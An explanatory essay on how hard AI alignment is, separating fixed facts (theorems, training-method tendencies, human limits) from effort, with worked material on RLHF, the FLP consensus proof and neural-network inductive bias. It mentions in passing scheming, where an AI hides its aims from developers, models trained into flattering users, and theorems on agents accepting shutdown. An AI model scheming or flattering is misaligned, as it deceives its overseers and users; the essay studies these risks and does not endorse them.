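# Which parts of AI alignment difficulty are fixed facts, and how much they determine

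## What alignment is and how AI systems are trained

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations outside its training. Researchers disagree about how hard this will be. Some expect companies' current methods to work on far more capable systems, while others doubt that any method could, even in principle. They disagree partly about effort, meaning the research, money, time, care and policy that people can increase or reduce, and partly about facts that may hold regardless of effort: which kinds of behaviour trained networks tend to develop, how much an observer can infer about a system's values from its actions, and what theorems imply about agents that accept being switched off.

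The word "alignment" has other uses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) sets out several definitions, including a narrower one on which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do, so aligning it means making it more reliable at its tasks. If a system has behaved well in every test, the narrow definition leaves little to ask, but on the broad one the test results are only evidence of alignment, because the system may be pursuing something that happens to coincide with the intention in the tested cases. Neither definition requires the intention to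 be good, so an assistant could be perfectly aligned with a fraudster.

Alignment difficulty is how much work, time and skill it would take to align a system of a given capability. Capability is part of the definition because a method that is good enough for a program that drafts emails may fail for one that runs a laboratory. Difficulty differs from risk, which also depends on whether developers do the work. A hurried developer could therefore create more risk with an easy problem than a patient one would with a hard problem.

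### Weights, loss and gradient descent

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the target. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer repeatedly calculates, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

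A network with a single weight *w* can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the network multiplies its input by *w*, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the target 6. If the loss is the squared error, (2*w* − 6)², its slope is 8*w* − 24. When *w* is 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. Moving *w* downhill by one tenth of the size of the slope changes it to 2.6 and cuts the loss to 0.64. The next step moves *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3. Large language models have billions of weights or more, and each step uses a batch of examples, but the basic procedure is the same.

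The first and longest phase of training a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of text gathered mostly from the web. A pretrained model therefore continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then went on to discuss the governor of Florida, executive orders and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, replied with two sentences giving Bush's name and his dates in office.

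### Policies, rewards and human ratings

That further training, called fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained weights and uses different data and targets. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives scores for them.

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, and a reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Lambert illustrates both with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. "Turn the heater on below 70°F, otherwise leave it off" is a policy. A reward function might give one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. For a language model, the policy is the network, which assigns probabilities to possible replies to a given prompt.

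Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best available policy under a given reward function. Lambert writes *J*(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and *J*\* for the highest expected total of any policy, so the regret of π is *J*\* − *J*(π). If the best thermostat rule earns 95 points in a day and another earns 60, the second rule has a regret of 35. Regret depends on the reward function too, so the same rule can have a different regret if the reward function also deducts points for fuel.

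Nobody can write down a reward function for a good reply to an arbitrary question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets round this by learning one from people's judgements. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

1. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on example questions with good answers, about 10,000 of them in the standard version of the recipe, so that it answers questions instead of continuing documents.
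2. People compare different answers to the same prompt and mark which is better. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that people preferred. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for this.
3. The first model generates answers to further prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

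If the usual reward model gives answers A and B scores of *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make these predictions match people's recorded choices as closely as possible.

Lambert calls the resulting signal a proxy at best. For that reason, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. A small β leaves the model freer to optimize for the score, including any mistakes in it.

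Some tasks need no human judge, because a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers can use the result directly as the reward. They use this form of reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The computing power it uses has also grown. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert expects the share to keep rising.

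### Many functions fit the same data

Every stage of training shows the network a finite set of examples, and a finite set of examples never determines how it will behave elsewhere. Suppose the data say that the input 1 should give 1, 2 should give 2, and 3 should give 3. The function *f*(*x*) = *x* fits perfectly. So does

*g*(*x*) = *x* + *c*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)

for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at all three training inputs. At the input 4, however, *f* gives 4 while *g* gives 4 + 6*c*, which is 10 if *c* is 1 and −2 if *c* is −1. By choosing *c* one can produce any output at all. The loss on the training data is zero in every case, so the loss cannot tell these functions apart. Mihail (2019), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, draws the blunt conclusion that learning an unknown function from data alone is impossible, since it can take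 any value outside the data.

Trained networks often do well on new inputs, so something besides the data must be narrowing the choice of function. This is the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to pick some of the functions that fit the data over others. The fact that several functions can fit the same data also matters for alignment. If people rate an assistant's answers only on questions where they know the truth, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the rater believes" receive identical ratings. The two rules produce different answers on the first question that the raters get wrong.

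One natural way to rank functions that fit equally well is by description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A phone number made of ten sevens has a short description ("seven, ten times"), whereas ten digits rolled on a ten-sided die generally have to be listed one by one. Switching programming languages changes this length by at most a fixed amount, roughly the size of a translator between the two languages.

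Few strings have short descriptions. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* zeros and ones but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than *n* digits, so at least one string of every length has no description shorter than itself. By the same count, fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. A preference for short descriptions is therefore strong, because it rules out nearly all strings. Every string has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians have proved that no program can calculate it for all strings.

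### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

Theorems about shutdown describe agents by what they would choose, using terms from decision theory. A preference ranks one option above another, such as tea over coffee. A lottery is an option whose outcome is uncertain, described by listing the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Most ordinary choices involve lotteries. For example, a commuter might choose between a train that always takes 40 minutes and driving, which takes 25 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2.

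Expected utility values a lottery by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility, multiplying each utility by the outcome's probability, and adding the results. If the commuter's utility is minus the minutes spent, the train scores −40 and driving scores (0.8 × −25) + (0.2 × −90) = −38, so driving is the better choice. If a 90-minute journey means missing a job interview and has a utility of −200, driving scores −60 and the train is better. Doubling all the utilities, or adding the same amount to each, would change neither choice.

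The numbers need not exist in the commuter's head. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences over lotteries meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The conditions include being able to rank every pair of lotteries (ties allowed) and never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward function can likewise represent what an agent wants, but it can also be just a signal that developers use in training. An agent trained on a reward function need not want what that function scores highly.

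### Credence about settled matters

The probabilities in a lottery can be credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. People hold credences about settled facts as well as future events. For example, after someone rolls a die under a cup, the result is fixed, but a player who cannot see it still does well to give a four one chance in six and bet accordingly.

Mathematics has purer cases, in which the reasoner lacks no data. The P versus NP problem is about whether a fast way to check answers to a problem always means that there is a fast way to find them. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still described it as unsolved at the end of November 2026. The answer is already yes or no, and although grants and faster computers may help someone find it sooner, they cannot change it. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017)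 stresses that this uncertainty is subjective, since whether a proof exists is not random. Researchers call it logical uncertainty, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines as uncertainty about the consequences of one's beliefs.

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for uncertainty about unproved theorems. A reasoner who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and whose probabilities respect logic, must give probability 1 to every theorem that follows from them, even one nobody has proved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) starts from this difficulty. *Logical Induction* (2016) addresses it by dropping the demand for perfect consistency at every moment. Its reasoner receives theorems one at a time from a slow process of deduction and revises its probabilities as it goes, aiming to give high probabilities to provable statements well before the process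 proves them. Mathematicians do something similar informally. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, it was tempting to become more confident that infinitely many primes come in pairs two apart, although the bound did not prove it.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859 and concerning how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate, recently went from conjecture to proof. It states that an infinite set of points, the non-trivial zeros of a certain function, all lie on one line. Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian reported in 2021 that trillions of them do, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. That was a reason for confidence, but no finite check could prove the hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model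 Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets software check each logical step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several checkers on the proof the next day and found every step valid.

Even then, credence did not reach 1. James Maynard of the University of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*. The same article notes that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody still has to check that this statement is the real hypothesis. The locations of the zeros stayed the same while confidence in the hypothesis changed.

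Several facts that bear on alignment may be of this kind. For example, the mathematics of a training method and its data already determine which functions the method favours, though people know the answer only in part. Such facts are fixed because no choice within a stated set of options would change them. Like the commuter, a developer may have to choose before knowing the answer, but the developer's odds reflect ignorance of a settled fact rather than variation like that in traffic.

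This complicates any single figure for how hard alignment is. Someone who gives a 30% chance that present methods will be enough may be unsure what the fixed facts are, how much effort people will make, or both. *How difficult is AI alignment* acknowledges that other factors matter too, such as whether the next technologies favour attack or defence, and holds them constant to look at alignment alone. Within alignment, this kind of separation is harder because effort and fixed facts affect the same outcome, so it is difficult to tell how much of the difficulty the fixed facts determine.

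## When part of the difficulty counts as fixed

Whether a fact is fixed can depend on what a person has the power to change. Suppose training a model with a certain method on certain texts makes it flatter its users. An engineer whose manager insists on that method and those texts can't prevent the flattery, but the manager could by choosing different texts.

Calling a fact "fixed" means little without saying which options are being considered. A fact is fixed relative to a set of options if it would be the same whichever option people chose, whether or not anyone knows it. Adding options can make a fixed fact changeable, but removing them cannot, because a fact that stays the same across a hundred options also stays the same across any ten of them. Two researchers may agree on how every training method behaves and still disagree about how much of alignment difficulty is fixed, if one is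 thinking of what a company can do this year and the other of what governments could do together in thirty years.

Joe Carlsmith's *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) similarly separates a "problem profile", set by nature, from a "competence profile", how well civilisation responds. His examples of the problem profile include which training regimes lead by default to scheming (an AI system hiding its aims from its developers while it pursues them), how much competitiveness developers lose by keeping an AI agent's reasoning legible, and which errors in a training signal lead to which kinds of misalignment. These are all facts about what would happen if developers took certain actions. Carlsmith calls the competence profile "up to us", but adds that any given "we" has limited control. For example, a company may be unable to change a rival's haste, while a government that can regulate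 both companies could.

### Four grades

The facts that may make alignment hard differ in how far someone must widen the options before they stop being fixed.

Theorems stay fixed however wide the set is. A designer can build a system that does not meet a theorem's conditions. The theorem then does not apply to that system, but it is still true.

A conditional fact about a training method has the form "if developers train this kind of network in this way on this data, it tends to behave like this". It stays true even if developers stop using the method, just as a glass is still fragile while it sits in the cupboard. Because training usually starts from random weights, such a fact may be about frequencies, for instance that nine in ten runs produce a model that flatters users.

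Facts about people and the physical world are fixed for practical purposes. Human raters tire, misjudge long documents and read only so many pages an hour. A company cannot change these limits much, though a sufficiently ambitious plan might. Carlsmith discusses "enhanced human labour", which includes running a faithful emulation of a human brain on a computer. As he understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, favour a worldwide pause followed by work of this kind. Their plan would change the abilities of human researchers, which an ordinary company plan takes as given.

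The results of effort are not fixed relative to any set that includes the effort. One example is whether a laboratory has a reliable test for deception by a given date. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports the view of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that political will for international coordination, together with heavy investment in safety work, could cut the existential risk from misalignment to 7%. If he is right, the amount of risk depends on effort. How much a given effort lowers the risk is still a conditional fact, which nobody can improve by trying harder. When an outcome depends on both effort and fixed facts, it is hard to say how much of it is due to each. Geneticists have found the same difficulty with variance shares, the fractions of the variation in an outcome that are associated with variation in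 one factor.

### Fixed, known and avoidable

A fact can be fixed whether or not anyone knows it, and whether or not people can avoid its consequences. An undiscovered reef is fixed, for example, but a ship may still avoid it by happening to take another route.

Gradient descent's inductive bias is similar in that the choice of network, data and settings fixes it, and researchers know it only in part. Developers can avoid a particular bias, such as one towards short descriptions, by changing one of those choices, but they cannot avoid bias altogether, because any method that learns from examples has to favour some of the functions that fit them over others.

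Human irrationality is only partly a fixed difficulty. People contradict themselves, and their choices depart from what they would want on reflection. Psychologists know a good deal about these errors, and developers can reduce them with better instructions, more time and tools that check a rater's work, even if some always remain. Whether developers can avoid the problem altogether depends on the task. For a proof or a piece of code, an automatic check can replace the rater. When the question is what people want, human behaviour and statements are the main evidence, so replacing the rater removes the evidence along with the errors.

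A theorem is fixed in the strongest sense, but its conclusion may still be easy to avoid if a designer can violate its conditions. How easy depends on what the designer gives up by doing so, as a well-studied case from outside AI shows.

### A proof that computers cannot be sure of agreeing

When a transaction touches records on several computers, all of them must either install the result or discard it. In 1985 Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, published a proof about this kind of agreement. Each computer, or "process", starts with a 0 or a 1. Processes exchange messages, and a process may at some point decide on 0 or 1, irrevocably. All that decide must choose the same value, and both values must be possible outcomes, which excludes the trivial protocol of always choosing 0. The proof asks for very little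 beyond this: that some process eventually decides. It also assumes a perfect message system that delivers everything correctly and exactly once. Three further conditions make the trouble:

- The processes are deterministic. The state of a process and the message it receives settle what it does next.
- The network is asynchronous. Messages can take arbitrarily long, processes can run arbitrarily slowly, and they have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time limits.
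- One process may stop without warning, and the others cannot tell a stopped process from a slow one.

Under these conditions every protocol has a possible run in which nobody ever decides.

A state of the system is "bivalent" if both outcomes are still possible. The proof first shows that some starting state is bivalent. Suppose instead that the inputs always settled the outcome. Some sets of inputs would then lead to 0 and others to 1, and changing the inputs one process at a time would lead from one kind to the other. Somewhere along the way, two sets with opposite outcomes would differ only in the input of one process, *p*. If *p* stops before it does anything, the other processes have the same information in both cases and so decide the same way, which contradicts the assumption.

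The central step is to show that from any bivalent state, the system can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, and still end in a bivalent state. Suppose instead that a certain message to *p* settled the outcome whenever it arrived. There would then be a moment when delivering it immediately led to one outcome and delivering it one step later led to the other. If that extra step belonged to a different process, the order of the two events would make no difference, since neither affects the other. The extra step must therefore belong to *p*. If *p* goes silent at this point, the others must be able to decide without it, because it may have crashed. But *p* may only be slow, and when it resumes, the outcome can still go either way, depending on whether *p* takes the extra step before receiving the message. This contradicts the others' irrevocable decision, so the message cannot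 always settle the outcome.

The processes can take turns forever, each receiving its oldest message in the way just described, so that the state is bivalent again after every turn. Every process keeps running and every message arrives, but no decision is ever made. Nothing fails in this run, but the possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because the processes must be able to decide even if any one of them stops.

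### The ways round the proof and their prices

Fischer and colleagues called for models with more realistic timing and for less stringent requirements, such as finishing with probability 1, rather than concluding that agreement is hopeless in practice. They also gave a deterministic protocol that works as long as a majority of processes are alive at the start and none stops during the run.

Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, had already found a way round by August 1983, five months after the three first presented their result at a conference. His processes flip coins. With five processes, of which up to two may crash, each round of the protocol goes as follows:

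1. Every process sends its current value to all five and waits for three votes.
2. If the three votes agree, it sends everyone a proposal for that value. Otherwise it sends a blank.
3. It waits for three of these second messages. If all three are proposals, it decides on the proposed value. If only one or two are, it adopts that value for the next round. If all are blank, it flips a coin to choose its next value.

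Two different values can never both be proposed in the same round, since each would need votes from three of the five processes. If one process sees three proposals, any other process that collects three of the five messages must see at least one of them. All the processes then enter the next round with the same value and decide on it.

When no process decides, the coin flips may still lead the processes to agree. In the worst case, a round of flips helps only if every coin lands the same way. The chance of that is 1 in 16 for five processes and about 1 in 560 trillion for fifty. Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of processes, but he proved that it stays constant if no more than roughly the square root of that number crash. His protocol also requires a majority of the processes to keep running, and he pointed out that every protocol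 does.

The 1985 theorem still holds when protocols can flip coins. Aspnes (2018) explains in *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* that the runs that never finish still exist, but together they have probability 0. If a coin-flipping protocol finished in every run, replacing the coins with a list of results written in advance would give a deterministic protocol that always finished, which the theorem rules out.

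Aspnes sorts the escapes that researchers have found into four kinds: randomness, assumptions about timing, devices that detect failures, and stronger operations on shared memory. Each has a drawback, and several of these drawbacks have shrunk. Early randomised protocols for *n* processes that share a memory needed a number of steps exponential in *n*². A later protocol needed about *n*⁴, and its successors about *n*² log *n*. For 100 processes, ignoring constant factors, that last improvement cuts the number of steps from 100 million to about 66,000. These figures assume the worst possible scheduler, which has access to every past coin flip and arranges events to cause as much delay as it can. Aspnes proved that no protocol can use fewer than about *n*²/(log *n*)² steps against that scheduler, so the number of steps has a fixed minimum. If the scheduler has no access to what happens inside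 the processes, there are protocols that need far fewer steps.

Engineers can instead require only approximate agreement. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (Lynch, 2025) describes work on processes that start with real numbers, such as measurements, and need only end with values close to one another. This is possible in an asynchronous network even when some processes are faulty.

The 1985 theorem fixes a trade-off, since no system can combine determinism, unlimited delays, tolerance of an undetected crash and a guaranteed decision. How much harder this makes an engineer's job depends on how easily the engineer can give up one of the four. Where an occasional extra round does no harm, the theorem adds almost nothing to the difficulty. The same reasoning applies to the philosopher Elliott Thornley's theorems about agents that accept shutdown, whose conditions concern an agent's preferences.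 How much these theorems add to the difficulty of alignment depends on what a designer loses by building an agent that breaks one of the conditions.

### Finding out and changing

Lynch recalls that she did not know how the consensus problem would turn out, so she worked both on finding an algorithm and on proving that none existed. The answer was a fixed fact that her research could reveal but not change. Learning it still had practical effects. Systems researchers had been designing protocols for committing transactions and arguing informally that they were correct, and the impossibility proof seemed to imply that these protocols were wrong. The citation for a prize the paper later won, which Lynch reproduces, credits it with pushing designers to state the circumstances in which their systems work.

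Ben-Or's protocol is a less obvious case. Its steps would have led to agreement with probability 1 even before he wrote them down, so in one sense he also only revealed a fact. But until then no engineer could have used them. Such a discovery gives people a new option, which can make a difficulty avoidable in practice when it wasn't before. A bank's network that runs the protocol, by contrast, exists only because somebody built it.

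Carlsmith illustrates the difference in alignment with an expedition through a dark cave whose walls have patches of toxic slime. A flashlight that shows where the slime is stands for evaluating risk, and a heat lamp that melts it stands for progress on safety. The expedition can also stop walking until the path is clear. He notes that the two tools overlap in real research, since learning when a system is safe is closely tied to making it safe.

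Finding out costs time, and sometimes acting on a guess is better. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, worked out how a computer could make this choice while trying to prove a logical claim. Their program searches for a counterexample. If it finds one, the claim is false, and if it searches the whole space without finding one, the claim is true. Part of the way through, it can already update its credence. Let *q* be the credence before the search and *m* the chance that the search so far would have missed every counterexample if the claim were false. The credence is now

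*q* / (*q* + *m*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose *q* is one half, and a false claim would have exactly one counterexample, equally likely to be anywhere in the search. If the computer has finished nine tenths of the search without finding a counterexample, *m* is one tenth and the credence in the claim has risen to about 91%. The computer should keep searching as long as the expected benefit of a better answer outweighs the harm from the delay.

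A developer who can test whether a training method produces some flaw is in a similar position. The test can change whether the developer uses the method, but not the method's tendency to produce the flaw. If the developer would use the method whatever the test showed, the test is worthless for that decision.

### What "solvable in principle" could mean

Many people who think alignment is very hard also say that it is solvable in principle. An online discussion, *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, asked them to explain this claim. The person who started it complained that researchers tend to make the claim confidently in one sentence, with at most a loose analogy as support, even though the whole field depends on it. The typical analogies were that humans can align with other humans, that language models already do much of what people want, and that engineers have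 solved other problems that looked impossible.

These analogies are weak evidence. Carlsmith argues that people feel comfortable with human motives largely because society limits what any individual can do, not because humans have a record of turning down power when they could take it. Today's language models likewise show what is possible at their level of capability, and alignment difficulty depends on capability.

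One reply in the discussion defined the claim that alignment is solvable in principle as "there are possible worlds where alignment is solved", counting every world that logic allows. On this reading, alignment would be solvable even if the solution could only have come in a history where nobody assassinated Abraham Lincoln, and only a contradiction could make it unsolvable. The questioner was asking a narrower question, whether people could reach a solution from the present state of the world. A third claim falls between these two, that some physically possible arrangement of matter would be an aligned system, whether or not anybody could find it. Someone can consistently accept the logical and physical claims and reject the practical one.

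Whether the difficulty counts as fixed depends as much on the standard of success as on the available options. The questioner's minimum requirement was control over an AI system's components that keeps it from causing human extinction, with a probability above some high floor that developers can guarantee. A guarantee is a demanding standard, and the exact standard can change the answer. The consensus problem, for example, has different answers depending on whether the processes must reach a decision in every run or only with probability 1. The question must also specify whether not building the system is an option. *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an earlier essay in Carlsmith's series, defines the problem relative to building superintelligent agents. It separates solving the problem from avoiding it or handling it in other ways, some of which give up most of the benefits of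 such agents, so a person could think the problem is unsolvable but the disaster is avoidable. The essay also suggests that large numbers of fast AI agents only somewhat smarter than humans might supply many of those benefits more safely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on alignment, says that nothing about it is impossible in principle. He thinks that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that work in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. The textbook would not change any fixed facts about training or minds, only what people know about which methods work. On his view, then, the danger comes from having to find those methods without it in the time available. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, quoted in Transformer, is far more hopeful but makes a compatible point: "Just because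 a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

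## Which functions neural networks favour

A training method's inductive bias, its preference among the functions that fit the data, has two main sources. One is the architecture, meaning how many layers of units the network has, how they connect, and what simple operation each unit performs on the numbers it receives. The other is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, such as gradient descent. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) also lists techniques that developers add to improve the bias, such as stopping training early or penalising large weights.

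Developers can change the architecture and the optimiser separately, so it matters how much each contributes to a network's bias towards certain functions. If most of the bias came from the architecture, changing the optimiser would have little effect on it. Researchers have tried to measure each one's share of the bias, and their results conflict.

### From weights to functions

A neural network's weights determine the function it computes. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies this mapping from weights to functions. Many settings of the weights produce the same function. For example, doubling every weight often leaves a network's yes-or-no answers unchanged. Some functions therefore come up more often than others when the weights are chosen at random. The probability of getting a function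 *f* this way is written P(*f*).

A perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, is small enough to work out by hand. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and that someone draws both weights independently from the same distribution, symmetric around zero. Six functions are possible:

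| Weights | The perceptron outputs 1 when | P(*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | never | 1/4 |
| Both positive | at least one input is 1 | 1/4 |
| First positive, second negative, first larger in size | the first input is 1 | 1/8 |
| First positive, second negative, second larger in size | the first input is 1 and the second is 0 | 1/8 |
| Second positive, first negative, second larger in size | the second input is 1 | 1/8 |
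| Second positive, first negative, first larger in size | the second input is 1 and the first is 0 | 1/8 |

There are sixteen ways to assign a 0 or 1 to each of the four possible inputs. A uniform draw would give each assignment a probability of 1/16, but the perceptron gives two of them a probability of 1/4 each and cannot produce ten at all.

Mingard and colleagues proved a general version of this. For a perceptron with *n* inputs and no added constant, the number of input combinations that get the answer 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. If the sizes of the weights are fixed and only their signs vary, each of the 2ⁿ sign patterns gives a different count. Symmetry makes all the patterns equally likely, so all the counts are too. For example, with sizes 2 and 1, the four patterns give counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

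With seven inputs there are 128 possible counts, each with probability 1/128. Only the function that always answers 0 has a count of 0, so that function has probability 1/128. Far more functions answer 1 about half the time, and all those with the same count share a probability of 1/128. Lopsided functions are therefore individually much more likely than balanced ones, and they tend to have short descriptions. The proof covers only perceptrons, but the same paper shows that, for very wide networks, adding layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

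### Why long descriptions are rare

For networks in general, Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a bound that Dingle and colleagues published in 2018 for a wide class of rules that turn inputs into outputs:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) estimates the Kolmogorov complexity of *f*, the length of its shortest description, and the constants *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, the upper bound is about a thousand times lower for a function whose description is ten bits longer.

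The bound follows from a counting argument. Suppose a function has a probability of at least 1/1000. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 1,000 functions can be that probable. The function is therefore among the first thousand in a list of all functions from most to least probable, and ten binary digits are enough to give its position. Those digits and a description of the network identify the function. So if the network has a short description, any common function has one too. An architecture usually does have a short description, because a few lines of code can define it even if it has billions of weights.

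Mingard and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the bound. The rigorous result applies only to true Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general, and nobody fully understands why computable estimates work as well as they do. It is also only an upper bound, so a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it. The bound therefore shows the direction of any bias but not that a bias exists. The perceptron theorem proves that a bias exists in one simple case, and the evidence for larger networks comes from experiments.

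### Seven inputs and 2^128 functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran such an experiment on a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and one output. A function gives an output of 0 or 1 for each of the 128 possible input combinations, so it can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such lists, about 3 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of 40 units each. The units were ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. The researchers checked that the network could produce almost any of the functions.

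The researchers drew ten billion sets of random weights, and the same functions came up repeatedly. If every function had been equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been below one in a billion billion, and hardly any of the lists of outputs would have had a short description. The frequencies followed a curve on which the *r*th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89*r*), so about one random network in 89 produces the most common function.

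The common functions were also simple. The researchers estimated complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is based on how well a list compresses, and every high-probability function had a low score. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for a function gave similar results. Drawing the weights from other distributions barely changed the curve.

If the curve holds for all 2^128 functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion samples can't reveal frequencies much below one in ten billion. But the simplicity bias among the most frequent functions was observed directly.

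The bias towards simple functions helps a network only when the right answer is also simple. When the same researchers trained the network on target functions of varying complexity, its errors on unseen inputs rose with the target's complexity, and it generalised badly from data produced by a random function. They expect most real problems to have enough structure for the bias to help.

### A proved bias of gradient descent

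Random weights show what the architecture contributes. The clearest result about the optimiser's contribution is a theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). It concerns a classifier that adds up weighted inputs and answers yes if the total is positive. The theorem assumes that the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Infinitely many choices then do so, and the theorem establishes which of them gradient descent approaches.

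The usual loss for such a classifier shrinks roughly as e^−*m*, where *m* is how far the total lies on the correct side of zero. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent can always reduce it by making the weights larger. The weights grow without limit, but only their direction affects the answers. Soudry and colleagues proved that this direction converges to the one with the maximum margin, meaning the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest examples, even though the loss has no explicit margin term. The result holds for any starting point if the steps are small enough and the loss has this exponential shape.

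This happens because an example's pull on the weights shrinks exponentially as *m* grows. An example with *m* = 10 pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with *m* = 20 (the ratio of e^−10 to e^−20). As the weights grow, only the examples nearest the boundary still have much influence, and gradient descent keeps pushing the boundary away from them.

Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. For almost all datasets, the distance from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, while the loss shrinks like 1/*t*. Going from a thousand steps to a million divides the loss by about a thousand but only halves the distance. A classifier can therefore keep improving long after it stops making mistakes on its training data.

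The same researchers say that the bias is specific to gradient descent, and that a different optimiser, such as the widely used Adam, would change it. For example, suppose two optimisers train the same classifier, which answers yes when the weighted sum of its two inputs is positive, on a single example with inputs (2, 1) and correct answer yes. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the two weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because the slope for each weight is proportional to its input. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step, raises the first weight and leaves the second at zero. On the new inputs (1, −3), the weighted sum from gradient descent is a positive multiple of 2 − 3 = −1, so the answer is no. The sum from coordinate descent is a positive multiple of 1, so the answer is yes.

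In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result to deep networks whose output scales in a regular way with their weights, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how to do machine-learning research. Large margins help explain good performance on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, notes that standard theorems guarantee that predictors with large margins generalise well.

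### Does the optimiser matter much?

The optimiser's bias might still be small compared with the architecture's, as the volume hypothesis implies. Under this hypothesis, weight settings that do well on new data occupy a much larger volume of weight space than those that do badly, among all the settings that fit the training data perfectly. Almost any method that finds a perfect fit would then probably find one that does well on new data.

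To test this, researchers compare trained networks with random networks that happen to fit the data. Suppose the two-input perceptron has only one training example, which says that the inputs (1, 0) should give 1. Three of its six functions fit: "at least one input is 1", with a probability of 1/4, and "the first input is 1" and "the first input is 1 and the second is 0", with 1/8 each. If we draw random weights until the perceptron fits the example, the three functions have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. These probabilities are the Bayesian posterior. If training gave the same proportions, the optimiser would add no bias of its own.

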